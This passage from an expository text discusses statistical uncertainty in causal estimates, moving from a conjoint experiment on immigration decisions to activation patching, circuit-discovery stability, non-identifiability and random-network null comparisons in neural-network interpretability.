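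Zhang and Gao run this test first and report the interval only if the test rejects. Otherwise they report that $\xi_S$ is zero. This procedure has the right coverage at zero, and also at any fixed positive value once the sample is large enough for the test to detect it. For a small effect that the test detects only half the time, the reported set would miss the true value at least half the time. They mention that it would be safer to report all values from zero upwards when the test doesn't reject.

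The method was applied to an experiment in which 1,396 Americans acted as immigration officials. Each respondent saw five pairs of fictional immigrants with randomly chosen attributes and decided whom to admit from each pair.

| Attribute | Total explainability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Job plans | 0.088 | 0.075 to 0.102 |
| Education and profession | 0.058 | 0.047 to 0.069 |
| Earlier trips to the US | 0.037 | 0.028 to 0.046 |
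| Language | 0.032 | 0.024 to 0.040 |
| Job experience | 0.016 | 0.011 to 0.022 |
| Origin and reason for applying | 0.016 | 0.010 to 0.021 |
| Gender | 0.001 | −0.000 to 0.003 |

The randomization test for gender had a p-value of 1, so the procedure reports zero. All three intervals for interactions with job plans included zero. Zhang and Gao didn't have the original researchers' full rules for assigning the attributes, so their test is exact only if its shuffling matched those rules.

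The assumption about the error is also doubtful here. A respondent either admits an immigrant or doesn't, and a yes-or-no outcome can't equal a function of the attributes plus an unchanging error unless the attributes have no effect or fully determine the choice. Without this assumption, the formula gives only a lower bound for $\xi_S$, because it misses effects that cancel out between respondents. If half of them favoured women and half favoured men equally strongly, gender would matter to every respondent, but its estimated explainability would be close to zero.

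## Causal effects inside the network: patching, circuits and their uncertainty

In the immigration experiment, nobody could observe how the same respondent would have judged the same immigrant with different job plans. With a network, we can observe both potential outcomes by running it on an input, changing one internal value, running it again and comparing the two outputs. No hidden confounder can differ between the runs, so the effect of one component on one pair of inputs is identified without assumptions about confounding. That effect has no standard error unless the network adds random noise. Researchers face uncertainty again when they generalise from that pair of inputs to a claim about how the network works.

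### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an internal value of a network with its value from another input and measures the change in output. It is a form of causal mediation analysis, which divides an effect into the parts that travel along different paths. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the effect of a component $e$ as

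$$S(e, x, x') = Y(x, M_e(x')) - Y(x, M_e(x))$$

Here $x$ is the original or "clean" input, $x'$ is a changed or "corrupted" one, and $M_e(x)$ is the value component $e$ takes on input $x$. $Y(x, m)$ is the output when the network receives $x$ and we set $e$ to $m$. The formula gives the indirect effect, the part of the input's effect that passes through $e$.

Consider a network with three nodes. The input $x$ determines a hidden value $M = 2x$, and the output is

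$$Y = x + \max(0, M - 3)$$

With a corrupted input of 0, patching sets $M$ to 0 and leaves $x$ unchanged. The last column of the table gives an approximation, which is explained below.

| Clean input | $M$ | Output | Output after patching | Exact effect | Gradient approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | −1 | −4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | −3 | −6 |

Changing the whole input from 2 to 0 would lower the output by 3, with 1 coming through $M$ and 2 through the direct path. The effect of $M$ depends on both the clean input and the corrupted input. With a corrupted input of 2, the effect in the last row would be −2.

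In a language model, the components are usually attention heads, which move information between words, and the layers that further process each word's information. The edges carry one component's output to another. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a prompt about a war that lasted from 1973 to "19", which the model should complete with a number above 73. The corrupted prompt replaces 1973 with 1901, so patching shows which edges carry the information that the war began in 73. Setting an edge's value to zero would instead remove everything it carries, including information unrelated to the year, so the effect of zeroing is a different estimand.

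### From one pair of inputs to a circuit

Researchers usually want a component's average effect over many inputs, $E[S(e, X, X')]$. If the three inputs in the table are equally likely, the average is −1.33. An average computed from a finite dataset is only an estimate of the expected effect, so it has an ordinary standard error.

Exact patching also takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 edges in the graph that Méloux and colleagues use, so 1,000 inputs would require more than 32 million patched runs. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, approximates all the effects at once. For each value, it multiplies the gradient of the output with respect to that value by the change that patching would make. At $x = 2$ the gradient with respect to $M$ is 1 and the change is −4, so EAP gives an effect of −4, while the exact effect is −1. Averaged over the three inputs,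 EAP gives −3.33 instead of the exact −1.33, and a larger dataset would not correct this error.

A variant, EAP-IG, applies Integrated Gradients between the clean and corrupted states. As $M$ goes from 4 to 0, the gradient is 1 for a quarter of the way and 0 for the rest, so its average over enough points is 1/4. Multiplying this by the change in $M$, −4, gives −1, the exact effect. In a large network, EAP-IG is still an approximation because many values change together along the path.

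The last step selects a circuit, a small part of the computation graph claimed to produce a given behaviour. A method might keep the edges with the highest average scores, up to a fixed number. Suppose two edges have true averages of 1.00 and 0.98, and each edge's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 across inputs. With 100 inputs, each average has a standard error of only 0.05. But if the errors are independent, the weaker edge has the higher average in 39% of datasets, and a circuit with room for only one of the two would then include the wrong one.

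### How much do circuits change?

Méloux and colleagues measured the instability at each step on three tasks, using GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. In indirect object identification, the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The other two tasks were subject-verb agreement and the greater-than task with years.

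They computed exact edge scores for GPT-2 small on two of the tasks. The standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the mean, and with EAP it often exceeded the mean. They conclude that an edge's effect is a volatile random variable rather than a fixed property. However, variation between inputs doesn't make the average wrong, just as differences between patients don't make a drug's average effect wrong. With 100 independent inputs, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of 5% of the mean.

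To see how the circuits vary, they resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement and ran EAP-IG on every resample. They compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. The circuit error is the fraction of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. The last column of the table comes from newly generated datasets instead of resampled ones.

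| Task and model | Circuit error, resampled data | Jaccard index, resampled data | Jaccard index, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than, Llama-Instruct | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Indirect object, Llama | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Indirect object, Llama-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
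| Agreement, Llama-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The average Jaccard index under resampling was 0.561, but this average combines very different cases. In four of the eight rows, the circuits disagreed with the full model on about two-thirds of the inputs or more. Circuits that match the model so poorly are not acceptable explanations, so their instability is little evidence of how stable good circuits are. The greater-than results for Llama are more worrying, because those circuits matched the model on 79% of inputs and still shared few edges across resamples.

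Resampling is meant to approximate collecting new data, but new datasets unexpectedly gave much more similar circuits, with an average index of 0.790. For Llama on the indirect object task, the circuit error was 0.15 with new datasets and 0.66 with resampled ones. This suggests that the two experiments differed in something besides the resampling, perhaps dataset size. The figure of 0.561 may therefore overstate how much a circuit would change with new data.

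The choice of method matters at least as much as the data. For Llama-Instruct on the greater-than task, seven configurations of the EAP family gave circuits of 10 to 33 edges. Méloux and colleagues compared each with the median circuit, which had 28 edges. One configuration aggregated scores by the median instead of the sum, and patched in values from corrupted inputs instead of average values. Its circuit had a Jaccard index of 0.086 with the median circuit, which, given their sizes, means they shared 3 of 35 distinct edges. Their circuit errors were almost the same, 0.20 and 0.19.

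Changing only the patched values gave an index of 0.571. The sizes imply that all 16 edges in this circuit were among the other circuit's 28, so the index can be low simply because one circuit contains the other. A small core of edges may also be stable across settings. When the researchers varied many settings at once for GPT-2 small, 464 edges appeared in at least one of 330 circuits, and a handful appeared in more than 80% of them.

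They also corrupted the inputs with random noise of different strengths. In GPT-2 small, the similarity between circuits varied most at a noise level of about 0.2. Each noise level defines a different corrupted input and therefore a different effect, so some of the difference between noise levels reflects a change of estimand rather than error.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Only one of the eight rows in the table meets this standard. The threshold is harder to meet for small circuits. Two ten-edge circuits that share nine edges have an index of 0.82, but two seven-edge circuits that share six have an index of 0.75.

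They acknowledge several limits to their study. The circuits all come from EAP-family methods, and the exact scores cover only one small model and two tasks. The tasks follow fairly clear linguistic rules, so results may differ on open-ended text. The Jaccard index counts every edge equally, however much it influences the output.

### Two sufficient pathways

Circuits that change from sample to sample may become stable with more inputs or better approximations. Under non-identifiability, however, several explanations remain possible even with infinite data and exact effects. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. An input $X$ is 0 or 1, two internal nodes $A$ and $B$ both copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1.

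When $X = 1$, setting only $A$ or only $B$ to 0 has no effect because the other is still 1, but setting both to 0 changes the output to 0. Someone who ablates one component at a time would therefore conclude that neither matters. This is called overdetermination, where several causes are each sufficient for the same result. The paper cites earlier work on language models in which other components compensated for an ablated one.

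The circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A, B\}$ all reproduce the network's outputs perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$, which play identical roles. In the earlier case of rescaled weights, the data could not determine them, but here we know every weight and still can't choose between the circuits by their outputs.

A different intervention can resolve the tie. When $X = 0$ and we set $A$ to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit $\{B\}$ wrongly predicts 0 because it omits $A$. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out $\{A\}$ in the same way, so only $\{A, B\}$ survives. The direction of patching also matters. Patching a corrupted value into either node alone in a clean run leaves the output unchanged, while patching a clean value into either node alone in a corrupted run restores the clean output. The reverse would be true if the output required both nodes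 to be 1. In a large network, redundant pathways may be active only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish them.

A stable circuit may not be the only valid one. Suppose a search always removes $A$ first, finds that the output stays the same, and then can't remove $B$ without changing it. The search returns $\{B\}$ on every resample, with a Jaccard index of 1, although $\{A\}$ is equally valid. Méloux and colleagues likewise point out that the instability they measured is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it.

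### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations of networks small enough to search almost completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR without error.

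They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit as a sequence of logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when exactly one is 1, and 1 when both are 1. The neuron computes OR if we count activations above 0.25 as "true", and AND if we raise the threshold to 0.75. We can also interpret later neurons in different ways, as long as each interpretation is consistent with those of the earlier neurons. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

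One can also start from an algorithm and search for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps under intervention. The researchers tested two candidate algorithms on the same network and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm. So even a perfect score on interventions did not identify a single algorithm or location.

Among networks that had any circuit interpretations, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, probably because the network had less spare capacity, but this trend stopped at about four gates.

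These counts include circuits with superfluous parts, since a circuit only has to give the right answers, so there are fewer serious rival explanations. However, the researchers report that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. They also acknowledge that large language models may behave differently from their toy networks. As a partial check, they trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

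### Comparing with a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain, and found "active" regions using a standard analysis that did not correct for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration on a BERT model with random weights. It reduces the network's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews to principal components at each layer, then correlates each component with the sentiment of the sentences. Several correlations are significant at the 5% level, although the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

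The paper deliberately omits a correction for multiple testing that would probably remove these findings. A second result is harder to dismiss, in which a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, also predicted sentiment better than guessing. A classifier can learn to tell "excellent" from "awful" even in a random network, because the two words produce different activations.

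The remedy is a computational null, a comparison system known to lack the mechanism in question. Let $T$ be the result of the analysis on the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy. Repeat the whole analysis on $B$ random networks and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

where $T_b$ is the result for random network $b$. If 3 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, $p$ is $4/101$, or 0.04. The added 1 counts the trained network itself, which makes the p-value valid by the same ranking argument as for conformal intervals. Without the 1, $p$ could be exactly zero, which no finite number of comparisons can justify. Twenty random networks are enough to reach 0.048.

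We already know that the trained network is not random, so we learn only about the analysis when we reject this null hypothesis. Rejection shows that the method gets a better result on the trained network than on an untrained one, and testing other claims requires different null hypotheses.

| Comparison | What a clear difference suggests |
|---|---|
| All weights random | The result depends on training |
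| Trained word embeddings, random later layers | The later layers add something to the embeddings |
| One block of layers with random weights | The result depends on what that block learned |
| Activations randomly rotated | The result depends on individual neurons, not just on the information in the layer |
| Labels shuffled | The analysis is not merely fitting arbitrary labels |
| An earlier stage of training | The result emerged later in training |
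| A random circuit in the same network | The chosen circuit is special |

The null has to be able to change the result. For example, a random rotation doesn't change the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe, so it can't serve as the null when testing one.

In a test with 1,000 sentences and 100 random networks, probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random versions. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the words and survives random processing. In a third experiment, on the small language model Pythia-160m, the final layers encoded the locations of places clearly better than random layers on top of the same embeddings. These experiments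 all tested probes, so they don't show how often circuit discovery would fail the same kind of test.

### Testing a proposed circuit

Shi and colleagues developed tests for circuits, three of which check for properties of an ideal circuit. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the performance of the rest of the model is unrelated to the full model's. The minimality test adds a random path to the circuit and measures how much the output changes when one of that path's edges is removed. An edge in the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it changes the output no more than that.

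The tests covered six circuits. Two came from networks compiled from known programs, and both passed all three tests. The other four had been found in trained models. Of these, the induction circuit, which continues repeated patterns, passed independence and minality, while a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The GPT-2 small circuits for indirect objects and for the greater-than task failed all three tests. About half the edges of the greater-than circuit could be removed without making it a worse approximation of the model.

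In the equivalence and independence tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes if the test fails to reject. Passing is easier with a small dataset, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often bad circuits pass. The equivalence test also does not account for the size of the differences between the circuit and the model, so a circuit that is far better than the model on half of the inputs and far worse on the other half would pass.

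Two more flexible tests compare the circuit with random ones and require evidence in the circuit's favor. The sufficiency test checks whether the circuit approximates the model better than at least 90% of random circuits do. With 100 random circuits, it has to beat at least 96 for the result to be significant at the 5% level. The two GPT-2 circuits did better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so they are far from arbitrary even though they failed the ideal tests.

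The other flexible test compares the damage from removing the circuit with that from removing a random one. Removing each of the four discovered circuits did significantly more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the network. But for the two GPT-2 circuits, replacing the values in the entire model did less damage than replacing only those in the circuit. This happened when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts but not when they were zeros, so a circuit's apparent importance depends partly on the choice of replacement values.

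### Four ways to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure, and the cases above show why they need different remedies.

| Failure | Meaning | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result varies with data, seeds or settings, or lacks a correction for multiple tests | Two edges with nearly equal scores change places | More inputs, resampling, corrections |
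| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the allowed kind fits poorly | Llama's circuits for agreement, if no circuit of similar size does better | A richer kind of explanation |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Circuits $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ | Further interventions, or reporting all of them |
| Mismatch between estimand and claim | The measured quantity is not the one the claim is about | A probe finds sentiment, and the researcher says the network computes it | A computational null, or a narrower claim |

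One result can involve several failures. The random BERT result involves both estimation error, from the uncorrected tests, and a mismatch between what the probe measures and what people conclude from it. The two greater-than circuits share only 3 edges but fit about equally well, which may reflect non-identifiability. But they come from different patching methods, and each disagrees with the model on about a fifth of the inputs, so estimation error and a change of estimand are also possible.

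### Useful without being unique

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues (2025) discuss this pragmatic view, in which people judge explanations by whether they help them predict and control a system. They also mention that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

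The comparison with physics holds only if the rival explanations agree about everything the user plans to do. Circuits $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ agree about the output for every ordinary input, so either can be used to predict it. But an engineer who wants to switch the behaviour off would be misled by $\{B\}$, which implies that disabling $B$ is sufficient when the real network would still produce the behaviour through $A$. For this purpose $\{A, B\}$ is the better explanation, even though it is larger.

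A useful explanation has to predict the results of the interventions people will use it for, on inputs that were not used to find it. It also has to do better than a suitable null, because an explanation of a random network can also score well on a practical benchmark. Suppose a circuit correctly predicts the effect of a planned edit on 360 of 400 new prompts. Its accuracy is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 87% to 93%. This interval covers new prompts of the same kind but not a retrained model. If random circuits of the same size reach 60%, the circuit is useful in practice even if other circuits would do as well.
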